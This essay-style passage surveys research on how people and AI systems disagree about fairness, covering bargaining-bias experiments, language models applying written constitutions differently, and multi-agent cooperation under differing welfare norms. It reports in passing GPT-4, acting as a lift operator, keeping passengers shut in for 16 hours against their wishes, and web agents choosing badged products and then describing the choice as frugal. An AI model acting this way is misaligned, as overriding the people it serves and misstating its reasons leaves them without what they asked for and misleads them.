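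The participants' guesses about the judge differed even though that question had a correct answer, so their disagreement can't have come only from the vagueness of "fair". Their roles must have changed how they read the evidence, which may also explain much of the gap in their fairness judgments.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), the researchers varied when participants learned their roles. Some knew before they read the evidence, and others found out only afterwards, just before they gave their estimates and negotiated:

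| When participants learned their roles | Gap in guesses about the judge | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | about $18,600 | 28% |
| After reading | about $6,900 | 6% |

By the time they negotiated, everyone had the same incentive to win, so a wish for money can't explain the difference. People who knew their role before reading the evidence apparently read it as an advocate would, and found their own side's arguments more convincing. Because chance decided who learned their role early, this is good evidence that the early knowledge caused the failed settlements.

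Professional negotiators may do the same. Teachers' unions and school boards usually accept that pay should match that of similar districts. But when Babcock, Loewenstein and Xianghong Wang asked union and school board heads in Pennsylvania to name comparable districts, the districts the unions named paid about $700 a year more on average than those the boards named. Strikes were more common where the two lists differed more. This is only a correlation, and a bitter relationship might cause both the strikes and the one-sided lists.

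Cappelen and colleagues looked for self-serving judgments among their Norwegian students and found few. If students had adopted whichever ideal favoured them, they could on average have justified keeping 59% when the ideals conflicted, compared with 50% when all three recommended an equal split. The share they proposed to keep rose only from 71% to 73%, which could easily be chance. But these students had only two investments and two rates of return to consider, all displayed on the computer, whereas a file of conflicting testimony gives people much more room to believe what suits them. The test was also indirect, since it measured what students took and never asked them what was fair.

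Warning people about the bias did little good. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein report that participants who had read about it expected their opponents to be biased but didn't correct their own estimates. Having participants list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating worked much better. The gap between the two sides' guesses of the judge's award fell from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

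## Do language models apply the same written principle in the same way?

The people who played opponents in the Texas lawsuit read the same evidence differently because each wanted their own side to win. A language model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, doesn't gain or lose money by how it reads a rule. If several models still read the same rule differently, something else must be the cause. Such differences would matter in practice because developers now write down the principles they want their models to follow. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec.

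### From a sentence to a training signal

A written principle can't train a model until someone or something applies it to examples. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method. In the first phase, a model answers a harmful request, a copy of it criticises the answer against a randomly chosen principle, and the model revises the answer. After several rounds, the developers train a new model on the revised answers. In the second phase, the new model writes two answers to each request, and a judge, which is also a language model, picks the one that better fits a randomly chosen principle. Reinforcement learning then makes the new model more likely to give answers like the ones the judge picked.

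In the second phase, the principle affects the new model only through the judge's choices. Suppose the principle is "minimise harm" and a user wants a blunt letter to end a friendship. One answer provides it, and the other offers a gentler version. A judge that counts only physical injury as harm has no reason to prefer the gentler letter, but one that also counts hurt feelings does. After thousands of such comparisons, two developers who started with the same model and principle could end up with one model that writes blunt letters and another that softens them.

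Constitutional AI research included experiments with a single, very general principle about the good of humanity. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes the researchers' warning that such a principle "simply leaves the interpretation" to the AI system, whose reading probably depends on the text it learned from.

More specific principles can also leave a lot open to interpretation. In an experiment by He and colleagues, GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. During a lockdown against a deadly virus, a couple wanted to go down to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors, and kept them shut after the researchers wrote that 16 hours had passed and one passenger was crying. It reasoned that the virus was a worse harm than confinement, a comparison the First Law doesn't settle.

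### Five judges and 56 rules

To measure how far models' readings differ, He et al. turned 56 principles from Claude's constitution into rules that begin "Your response must". Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether a chatbot's answers in real conversations complied with them. The models applied all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations and the five most disputed rules to 5,000.

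They measured disagreement by entropy. If p is the share of judges that find an answer compliant, then

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when a panel is unanimous, 0.72 when it splits four to one, and 0.97 when it splits three to two. The maximum is 1, for an even split. Because a single dissenter raises entropy most of the way to the maximum, an average entropy can make disagreement look worse than the individual votes do.

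On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented from the majority in more than half of the conversations. Dissent was most common on the rule to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and fair treatment (94% of conversations) and the rule to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit" (86%). The equality rule had an average entropy of 0.81, which means the panel split three to two in roughly half of all conversations.

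The judges may disagree partly because few people raise equality with a chatbot. A strict judge would fail an answer that repairs a spreadsheet formula because it doesn't clearly recognise any right, while a lenient judge would pass it because it doesn't deny one either. These two judges could have the same view of equality and disagree only about what the rule requires when the subject never comes up. But this can't explain all of the disagreement, because a rule to "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty has the same form, and the panel disagreed about it in only 24% of conversations.

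### Two remedies from the law

Courts limit disagreement over statutes partly by using accepted methods of interpretation. He and colleagues adapted 12 of these and told all five models to use the same one. Under the "narrow" method, for example, a model judges the case by the ordinary meaning of the words, and under the "broad" method by what the author of the rule wanted to achieve. The table gives average entropies for the five most disputed rules.

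| Rule | No method | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Most methods helped, but a designer would have to choose one for each rule separately. Treating anything a rule doesn't list as excluded worked best for the rules on equality and human control and worst for the rule on assumptions about the user. Even the best results leave plenty of disagreement. A single conversation can score at most 0.97, so an average of 0.55 means that more than half of the conversations still had some disagreement.

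The other remedy was to rewrite the rules, much like amending a statute. A small language model proposed new wordings for five other rules, and the researchers looked for versions that lowered entropy without changing the meaning much. Changing "discourage and oppose" torture to "not promote or condone" it cut entropy from 0.27 to 0.03. Replacing "minimize overall threats to humanity" with a rule to prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm cut it from 0.41 to 0.03.

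Most of the seven people who compared the chosen versions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning. But a soup recipe clearly complies with the new rule on torture and only arguably with the old one, so judges may agree more partly because the new rules require less. A cruder version of the procedure turned "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme", which is easy for judges to agree on but loses the meaning of the original principle.

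A more serious limitation is that the researchers tested the rewritten rules on only one model, which applied each of the 12 methods in turn to stand in for 12 readers. This may be a poor substitute for testing different models. The one model's verdicts under the equality rule hardly changed from method to method, which made the rule among the most stable of the 56, yet the five models disagreed about it more than any other rule.

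A later study supports this worry. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, asked six models, including GPT-5.4 mini, which of two answers a given principle favoured. When two models both thought the principle applied, they picked the same answer 72% of the time. Rewriting the principles raised this only to 73%. But when a single model judged the same cases again, it repeated its earlier picks only 80.5% of the time. Much of the disagreement between models therefore comes from each model's own inconsistency, and different readings account for perhaps eight percentage points.

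Clifford and colleagues also compared two ways to combine a list of principles. In one, a model read the whole list and chose an answer. In the other, it voted on each principle separately, and a simple count of the votes decided the answer. The two methods gave the same answer 73% of the time, or 78% with rewritten principles. Judges who agreed about every principle could therefore still reach different verdicts if they weighed them differently.

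### Three hundred lines on harassment

Much longer definitions seem to work better. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) wrote definitions of harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime for the technology company Cisco. The harassment definition runs to over 300 lines and includes required elements, exclusions and worked examples. Whenever models from different companies disagreed about a conversation, Berlin and Swanda looked for the gap in the definition and added a ruling.

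They then tested the definitions on held-out conversations. The table shows how often, per 1,000 conversations, each model disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about whether someone intended harassment.

| Model | One-paragraph definition | Full definition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 |

For GPT-5.4 Mini, disagreement fell by a factor of 57. Nano, the smallest model, improved less because it tended to react to harmful-sounding words and miss the exclusions. Agreement on hate speech had less room to improve, since Gemini and Opus disagreed in only 1.5 conversations per 1,000 under the short definition.

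These rates are low partly because most conversations are harmless, and any sensible judge would pass them. Some categories in the sample contained very few violations, as few as 16 for harassment. Agreement was lower on a benchmark of harmful requests. With the full definition of nonviolent crime, three leading models failed to reach a unanimous verdict on 84 cases per 1,000, compared with 301 for three human annotators who worked from the same document. The annotators often relied on first impressions, or chose one category when several applied. Berlin and Swanda think a person can't keep such a long definition in mind while judging, whereas a model rereads it each time.

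The leading models still disagreed 191 times on the ordinary conversations. In most of the cases the researchers checked by hand, two provisions applied and each model cited a different one, such as the rule against slurs and the exemption for education. The definitions also used labels such as "HIGH" or "MODERATE" to set how cautious judges should be, but the models interpreted these labels differently.

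When OpenAI tests whether models follow its Model Spec, it gives the model that grades the answers a short note on what would count as compliance in each case. OpenAI found that these notes make grading more accurate, even though the Spec alone should in theory be enough.

### When two good values conflict

Judging whether a message is harassment involves only one principle. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied what models do when principles conflict. They took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%. A model can do the task as asked or protect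 the company from a bad decision, but it can't fully do both.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests. Claude 4 Opus then scored every answer on each of the two values, from 0 if it strongly opposed the value to 6 if it strongly favoured it. For each value, Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores, and they used the larger of the two results as the request's disagreement score. If six models write the paragraph as asked and score 5 for sticking to the task, while the other six add warnings and score 2, the standard deviation for that value is 1.5, which is their threshold for high disagreement.

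At least two models differed significantly on each of over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on over 70,000. These figures don't measure how often models differ in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to provoke conflict and made many of them more one-sided. But Claude models consistently gave more weight to ethical responsibility, Gemini models to emotional depth, and OpenAI's models to efficiency. Models from the same developer also differed on other values, such as business effectiveness, which some models expressed 4.5 times as often as others.

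### One specification, five models

Some of these differences must come from the developers' different documents, so Zhang and colleagues compared five OpenAI models, all of which should follow the Model Spec. After removing near-duplicates, they still found more than 26,000 requests on which these five showed high disagreement.

One reason is that the Spec's principles can conflict. A model should "assume best intentions" but also withhold dangerous information, so it must breach one of these principles when a question has both a plausible research use and some potential for harm. The five models all failed a compliance check on 9.7% of the requests they disagreed about most, compared with 0.7% of those they disagreed about least. The researchers take this as a sign that many of the faults are in the Spec.

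The Spec also leaves room for different answers that all comply. When a user in danger asked how to build weapons from household items, every model refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, while others only refused. The judges passed all the answers, so judgments of this kind would not steer a model toward the more helpful ones.

The judges themselves read the Spec differently. Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each checked 5,000 answers and found problems in 48%, 36% and 37% of them. On average, two judges agreed 72% of the time. That sounds respectable, but judges who flagged answers at random at the overall rate of 40% would agree 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement the judges covered:

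kappa = (72 − 52) / (100 − 52) ≈ 0.42

In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot provided one. o3 rated the response compliant because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude rated it a violation of the Spec's requirement of factual accuracy because it left out two well-established theories. o3 was stricter in another case, where it failed a lesson on how banks assess loans for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude passed the lesson.

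If judges like these supplied the training signal, some of their picks would push a model towards an answer and others away from it. Anthropic says in its summary of the study that such mixed signals lead models to resolve the same conflict in different ways. Earlier training presumably decides much of what these signals leave unsettled, and the five OpenAI models differ in size and age.

Some differences in models' responses are unrelated to how they interpret a principle. For example, Claude 4 Opus refused to outline a course of study in synthetic biology, probably because Anthropic runs it with an extra filter that blocks content about biological weapons.

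### Are newer models converging?

Models have become better at following their own developer's document. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* tested successive models with scenarios designed to make them violate these documents. Violations of Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% with Sonnet 4.6, and violations of OpenAI's Model Spec fell from 11.7% with GPT-4o to 3.6% with GPT-5.2. This makes each family more predictable, but it needn't make the two families behave more alike, because their documents differ.

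Models from different developers agree on many everyday moral questions. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), pairs of leading models gave the same verdict 91% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.815. That kappa is almost twice the one for the three judges of the Model Spec, but those judges had to apply a long document to requests that mostly involved conflicts of values. The models also closely matched the majority of human annotators, though they cited different moral grounds. Verdicts that rest on different grounds may differ in unfamiliar cases, as they did for the farmers whose equal shares came from two different rules.

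*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten models 3,000 dilemmas and found a correlation of at least 0.99 between any two models' choices. This is weaker evidence of agreement than a count of matching verdicts, because the correlation compares the models' overall profiles across ten values. Two models that each favoured tradition in 30% of the dilemmas would look identical on that value, even if they favoured it in different dilemmas.

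Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found the opposite trend. On a moral psychology questionnaire about the concerns that underlie moral judgments, more capable models differed more from one another and from a sample of Americans. Together, the results suggest that models increasingly agree about clear cases and detailed rules, but not that they are coming to share underlying priorities.

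### From stated values to choices

A model can also endorse a value in the abstract and then not act on it. *Knowing But Not Doing* found a correlation of only 0.32 between the values models reported and the values behind their choices. The correlation for people was little higher, at 0.41.

The size of this gap depends heavily on which answers researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values in the abstract, then inferred a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the rank correlation between its two rankings was about 0.2. When it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because only its firmer preferences counted. But when models could also answer that way in the dilemmas, many made so few clear choices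 that their correlations fell to around zero or below.

Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of the values into its instructions, but this didn't reliably narrow the gap between the model's stated ranking and its choices. The Claude models' choices matched their rankings less well than before. Earlier work had found a clear improvement with a list of three values and a much smaller improvement with six, so a list of 16 may be too long for models to act on.

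*The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues, 2026) directly studied how agents turn words into actions. The researchers built copies of six websites, including a shop, a restaurant guide and a flight-booking site. They had four web agents, which are language models that can click, type and scroll, carry out 14 tasks on them. Some agents received an abstract value such as tradition or frugality, some received a concrete preference such as vegan food or saving money, and others received neither. The researchers analysed 427 completed runs.

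Agents given an abstract value usually began by working out what it meant for the task. One that had to pick a café for someone who valued tradition decided to look for family-owned or long-established places. Agents given a concrete preference tended to go straight to a search term or filter, such as "discount headphones", and explored less. Concrete wording still left some room for interpretation. Several agents decided they had satisfied a preference for self-service just by doing the task online.

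The researchers compared routes through the websites by counting pairs of consecutive actions, such as a search followed by a filter. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same mix of steps), similarity averaged 0.17 between runs with the same value or preference and 0.08 between runs with different ones. Guidance therefore affected the routes, but even agents with the same guidance mostly took different steps. Some of this variation is unavoidable, because buying milk and renting a car require different actions.

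Discount and bestseller badges often influenced agents' choices more than the stated value did. GPT-4o took an average of 5.9 steps on tasks without badges and 2.6 on tasks with them, and the effect held across agents when the researchers controlled for task type. Agents shopping for headphones for a frugal user consistently chose the first pair with a discount badge, even when comparable pairs without a badge cost less, and then described the choice as frugal.

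Agents given no value to follow mostly defaulted to cheap or highly rated options. All the milk and headphones they bought were among the cheapest 40% on offer. Some agents chose in a similar way even when they were given a value. When asked to honour tradition, they said they would look for a family-owned café, but then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result.

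## How much must agents' utilities agree for cooperation to work?

The friends who chose car sharing cooperated although their ratings and weights had little in common. In some situations people can cooperate despite such large differences, but in others a small difference is enough to cause a crash.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the players' utilities can differ a lot and still support cooperation. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Both accept a norm against defecting, so each subtracts a penalty, which serves as the norm's weight, from its own payoff when it defects. The table shows the values of the two actions at different penalties.

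| Penalty | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defect (5 against 3) | Defect (1 against 0) |
| 1.5 | Defect (3.5 against 3) | Cooperate (0 against −0.5) |
| 2.5 | Cooperate (3 against 2.5) | Cooperate (0 against −1.5) |
| 4 | Cooperate (3 against 1) | Cooperate (0 against −3) |

Any penalty above 2 makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other player does. Players with penalties of 2.5 and 4 will therefore cooperate without knowing each other's penalties or predicting each other's choices. Their utility functions still conflict, since each would rather be the lone defector than the victim of one. But a player with a penalty of 1.5 will exploit a player with a penalty of 4. Raising the lower penalty to 2.5 would make that player cooperate, and raising it further, even to 400, would not change the player's choice.

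Players can also cooperate because they care about each other's payoffs. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) lets players exchange shares of their rewards and looks for the largest share they can keep while still preferring to cooperate. If each player in this game keeps a share s and gives away the rest, defecting against a cooperator is worth 5s and cooperating is worth 3, so s can be at most 60%. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5(1 − s) and defecting is worth 1, so s can be at most 80%. Players can therefore keep up to 60% and meet both conditions. Their utilities would be identical only if they kept 50%, in which case both would maximise the total.

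The gap can be wider in larger groups. By the same calculation, each person in a four-person public goods game with a common pot can keep half, whereas identical utilities would require each to keep only a quarter. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to games that unfold over many steps.

An older measure, from *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011), is the smallest multiple of the group's total payoff that must be added to each player's own payoff to make the group's best outcome stable. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that multiple is 2, which is equivalent to keeping 60%. Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, report that interventions guided by this measure had positive effects on simulated agents. Both measures need a common unit for the players' payoffs, but the penalty does not.

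### Two cars and one bottleneck

In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone can see which outcome counts as cooperating, but at the bottleneck that Kampik and colleagues describe, either car could go first, and the two have to agree on which. Car A needs 20 time units to get through and car B needs 10, so A would wait 10 units for B, and B would wait 20 for A. Each car's utility starts at 1 and drops by 0.1 for every 10 units it waits.

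| Who waits | A's utility | B's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Kampik and colleagues define a conflict of interests as a situation in which no combination of actions is best for every agent. The cars have such a conflict. Comparing the products resolves it, with A waiting and B driving.

The method works only if both cars do the same calculation. Suppose A counts its own delay at 0.21 per 10 units instead of 0.1. A then finds a product of 0.79 if it waits and 0.8 if B waits, so it drives. B still uses the shared rate and drives too, so they crash even though both have sincerely applied the same principle. The threshold is exactly twice the shared rate, since at 0.19 A would find a product of 0.81 and wait.

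A car can also cause trouble by giving its own delay too little weight. If B counted its own delay at 0.04 per 10 units, it would put the product for its own waiting at 0.92, and both cars would wait. But if both cars counted A's delay at 0.21, perhaps because both knew that A was carrying a patient, B would wait and A would drive. Avoiding a crash depends more on the cars using the same numbers than on those numbers being right.

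Kampik and colleagues use a shared value system, which converts a given consequence into the same utility for every agent, and their program assumes that all agents have consistent specifications. The agents also need to use the same procedure for choosing actions. In the concert example, if both agents compare the products of their utilities, they go to hear Mozart. Under a third procedure, they consider only combinations that neither agent would want to leave on its own, and they go to hear Bach, with utilities of 6 and 1.1. If one agent used the first of these procedures and the other used the second, they would go to different concerts and get a utility of 1 each, even though they knew each other's tastes perfectly.

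### Which agreement is fair?

Real negotiations often have several possible agreements that would benefit everyone, but the parties prefer different ones. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls this a bargaining problem, meaning a game with several stable, Pareto-optimal outcomes over which the players have conflicting preferences. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. If the players use different principles to choose among these outcomes, they have a normative disagreement.

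Suppose two companies have each built a system to negotiate for them. The systems must choose between contracts B and S, and both companies get nothing unless the systems choose the same one. If B is worth 3 to the first company and 2 to the second, and S is worth 2 to the first and 3 to the second, the obvious solution is for the systems to toss a coin that both can see, which gives each company an expected 2.5. This is optimal under every impartial welfare function, meaning one that ignores which company is which.

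The solution is less obvious if B is worth 4 and 1, and S is worth 2 and 2:

| Welfare function | B (4, 1) | S (2, 2) | Coin toss (3, 1.5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | B |
| Worst-off | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | S |
| Product | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | Coin toss |

If the first company's system maximises the sum and the second's protects the worst-off, the first chooses B, the second chooses S, and both companies get nothing. Neither system is cheating, and each could defend its choice to an impartial judge. A shared commitment to impartiality can't settle the choice between B and S, though it does exclude some demands. If the options were worth (15, 10) and (1, 11), for example, no impartial welfare function would rank the second higher.

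The sum and the worst-off rule also depend on interpersonal comparisons. If we measured the second company's utilities in units a third of the size, B would be worth 4 and 3, and S would be worth 2 and 6. The sum would then be higher for S, and the worst-off rule would select B. So two systems that maximise the sum can pick different contracts if they use different scales, much as two impartial observers can disagree because they have different extended preferences.

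John Nash's product rule avoids this problem, because tripling one side's utilities triples every product and leaves their order unchanged. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, avoids it too. Here it also selects the coin toss, which gives one side 3 out of a possible 4 and the other 1.5 out of a possible 2, or 75% each.

The two rules don't always choose the same outcome. If the contracts were worth (10, 2) and (6, 6), the product rule would pick the second for certain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would pick a lottery with a 37.5% chance of the first contract and a 62.5% chance of the second. The lottery's expected values are 7.5 and 4.5, again 75% of each side's best. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) uses these two rules as its example of how cooperation can fail even when everybody knows all the payoffs.

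### Agents that trained apart

Stastny and colleagues tested whether learning agents run into this problem by comparing self-play, in which agents that trained together play each other, with cross-play, in which agents that trained separately meet for the first time. Cross-play is closer to what happens when two companies deploy systems they built independently.

They used two learning methods. The first is a version of tit-for-tat. The agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises a given welfare function, and a punishment policy to use against anyone who departs from the cooperative one. The second, LOLA, takes into account how an agent's moves will change what its opponent learns, and has no explicit welfare function.

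Two of the four games, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins, have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two are bargaining problems. In one, the players repeatedly choose between payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2). In the other, two players can collect a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and one of them gains more from it. Each player can also collect a coin of its own colour without the other's help. The total payoff is highest if they always take the cooperation coin, but under a welfare function that penalises inequality, the player who gains less from it may sometimes take its own coin instead.

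The researchers scored each pair of agents from 0 for a complete failure to 1 for an outcome that was optimal under at least one of the welfare functions. In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining problems, scores fell slightly in cross-play when the agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones.

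LOLA agents also failed in the repeated choice between contracts. Some training runs settled on one contract and some on the other, and agents from different runs couldn't agree. Nobody had given them conflicting norms, so incompatible norms can apparently arise by chance during training.

Punishment can make the disagreement worse. In the game with the cooperation coin, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a partner's attempt to reduce inequality for selfishness and punished it. An agent that strictly enforces its own reading of a norm may therefore punish others for following theirs.

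### Agents that can change norms

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is to give an agent several acceptable welfare functions instead of one. This norm-adaptive agent starts with one and picks again from its set if its partner seems to be following a different one. It punishes only behaviour that it can't explain this way. Suppose the two negotiating systems each accept both the sum and the worst-off rule, start with one at random and pick again at random after every mismatch. They match half the time, so on average they lose only one round before they settle.

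The table shows cross-play scores in the game with the cooperation coin. "Flexible" agents accept both welfare functions.

| First player | Second player: sum | Second player: less inequality | Second player: flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Flexible | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the first player maximised the sum and the second wanted less inequality, they scored only 0.12. Making the second player flexible raised this to 0.69, and making the first flexible raised it to 0.91. When the players swapped norms, they scored 0.92 without any flexibility. This is probably because a favoured player who wants less inequality is willing to let its partner take extra coins, but a partner who maximises the sum never takes any, so they don't conflict. A disadvantaged player who wants less inequality takes coins that the favoured player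 regards as stolen. Whether a disagreement does damage can therefore depend on who holds which view, as well as on how far apart the views are.

Flexible agents pay a price, because stubborn ones can exploit them. If we leave out the first few rounds, the contract example gives each company these average payoffs:

| | Company 2 insists on S | Company 2 is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 insists on B | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
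| Company 1 is flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each company does best by insisting if the other is flexible, and by being flexible if the other insists. This replaces their first bargaining problem with a new one, over who should give way. They might agree on a rule for that too, and Stastny and colleagues allow for such higher-order norms, but companies can also disagree about those.

Any algorithm would face this trade-off. Suppose neither contract, once agreed, gives anyone a reason to break it. Then company 1 can't get more than 2 from a partner that follows the norm behind S, because otherwise it would have a reason to break S. Likewise, company 2 can't get more than 1 from a partner that follows the norm behind B. So if company 1 sticks to B's norm and company 2 sticks to S's, they get at most 2 and 1, even if they can communicate. An agent that does better against partners with other norms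 must have an exploitable policy.

Baumann argues that agents can often still cooperate partially when their different ideas of fairness prevent full cooperation. He recommends punishments proportional to the offence, so that one disputed move doesn't end cooperation permanently.

Stastny and colleagues assume that agents know each other's payoffs and share an accurate model of their environment. Without this assumption, a negotiator could claim that S is worth only 0.5 to it, and the other side would have trouble telling whether the negotiator held a different norm or was lying.

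### Can we measure agreement directly?

A single number for how far a group's utilities agree would be useful if it predicted how well the group does. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) propose one, "collective alignment", for settings where people delegate decisions to artificial agents. They rescale each agent's utilities to remove the arbitrary zero and unit, then measure how far these are from the utilities of a hypothetical agent that cares only about the whole group's welfare. Agents with stronger preferences count for more. The measure is 1 if and only if all the agents have identical preferences.

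In an experiment with randomly generated games of about ten outcomes each, people's welfare rose with collective alignment when the other factors stayed fixed. But Sourbut and colleagues also prove that agents can lose almost all of the welfare they could have had in games where collective alignment is as close to 1 as you like. This can happen even when each agent shares its owner's preferences exactly and responds perfectly to the others, and the game has only one stable outcome.

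The traveller's dilemma, a game devised by the economist Kaushik Basu, shows that cooperation can fail even when players' utilities almost completely agree. Two players each name a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets $2 extra and the other gets $2 less. The players' payoffs therefore never differ by more than $4. If both name 100, each gets $100. But naming 99 against 100 pays $101, naming 98 against 99 pays $100 instead of $99, and so on. The only outcome in which neither player could gain by changing only their own number is the one in which both name 2 and get $2 each. The small part of their utilities on which they disagree leads to this outcome because it determines what each gains by undercutting the other.

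Delegation poses a further problem. Suppose two personal assistants rank every option and lottery exactly as their owners do, and together they maximise the sum of their own utilities. The result will be Pareto-optimal for the owners, but it need not maximise the sum of the owners' utilities, because one assistant may express its owner's preferences on a larger scale than the other, which gives that owner more weight. Checking each assistant against its own owner would not reveal the difference in scale.

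### Mixed populations of moral learners

The penalty example suggests that agents with quite different moralities can cooperate if each has a strong enough reason not to defect. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi tested this in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using pairs of learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each learner's only reward was a moral one, based on the sum of both payoffs, duty, kindness or equality.

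In the prisoner's dilemma and two other games, the learners that maximised the sum of payoffs, followed the duty or valued kindness always ended up cooperating with one another, in any combination. They did so although their utilities differ greatly, since the first counts both payoffs and the other two ignore payoffs. But a selfish learner exploited each of them in every run of the prisoner's dilemma. Even the duty-based learner kept cooperating with a defector, because doing so did not lower its own utility.

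Equality was a weaker basis for cooperation. Two equality learners ended in mutual defection, which is also an equal outcome, in half of the runs. Equality learners also exploited other moral learners in 15–20% of runs, although longer training slowly led them to cooperate.

Cooperation depends as much on the game as on the players. In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation gives each player the highest possible payoff, but cooperating alone is risky. In this game, the selfish learner reached mutual cooperation with the sum, duty and kindness learners in more than 55% of runs.

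In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), the same researchers, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, then let agents choose partners based on what everyone had done last. Each population had 16 members of nine types: a selfish type, the four moral types, and an antisocial opposite of each moral type. One type had eight members and the others had one each.

About 70% of moves were cooperative in populations where most agents maximised the sum of payoffs or valued kindness. Eleven of the 16 agents in these populations had a pro-social reward, so we would expect roughly this rate if those agents cooperated and the others didn't. A population with a majority of duty-based agents also had 11 pro-social members, but only 60% of its moves were cooperative. The duty-based agents almost always cooperated, but they chose aggressive partners. They were penalised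 only for betraying a cooperator, and the safest way to avoid that penalty was to avoid playing with cooperators. The antisocial agents earned especially high payoffs at their expense.

Selfish agents mostly defected in these populations. They cooperated most, close to 40% of the time, when the majority valued equality. This is odd because the equality agents also cooperated only about 40% of the time. It shows that a population's behaviour is hard to predict from its members' values.

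Differences in how much agents care about others can sometimes help a group. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) trained populations whose members differed in how much they cared about others' rewards. In a harvesting game, mixed populations had a higher median return than uniform ones. In a second game, Cleanup, the population with the highest total return was a mixed one with a high average level of concern for others. In uniformly altruistic populations, a few members ended up with most of the rewards, so the distribution was less equal than in most other populations.

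Learners may not need moral preferences to escape mutual defection. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), purely selfish agents could avoid it when some learned faster than others. If so, we can't infer that agents share a norm, or have one at all, just because they cooperate.

### Language models at the bargaining table

Language-model agents, unlike the agents at the bottleneck, can argue before they act. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), agents with different ethical leanings negotiated how to allocate resources. A structured debate produced a fairer allocation than either agent's own flawed proposal, and stronger disagreement led to more correction. The opposite happened to Stastny and colleagues' agents, which could signal a different view of fairness only through moves that their partner might punish. But whether an allocation is fairer depends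 on the standard of fairness, and agents that disagreed about the standard could also disagree about whether the debate had helped.

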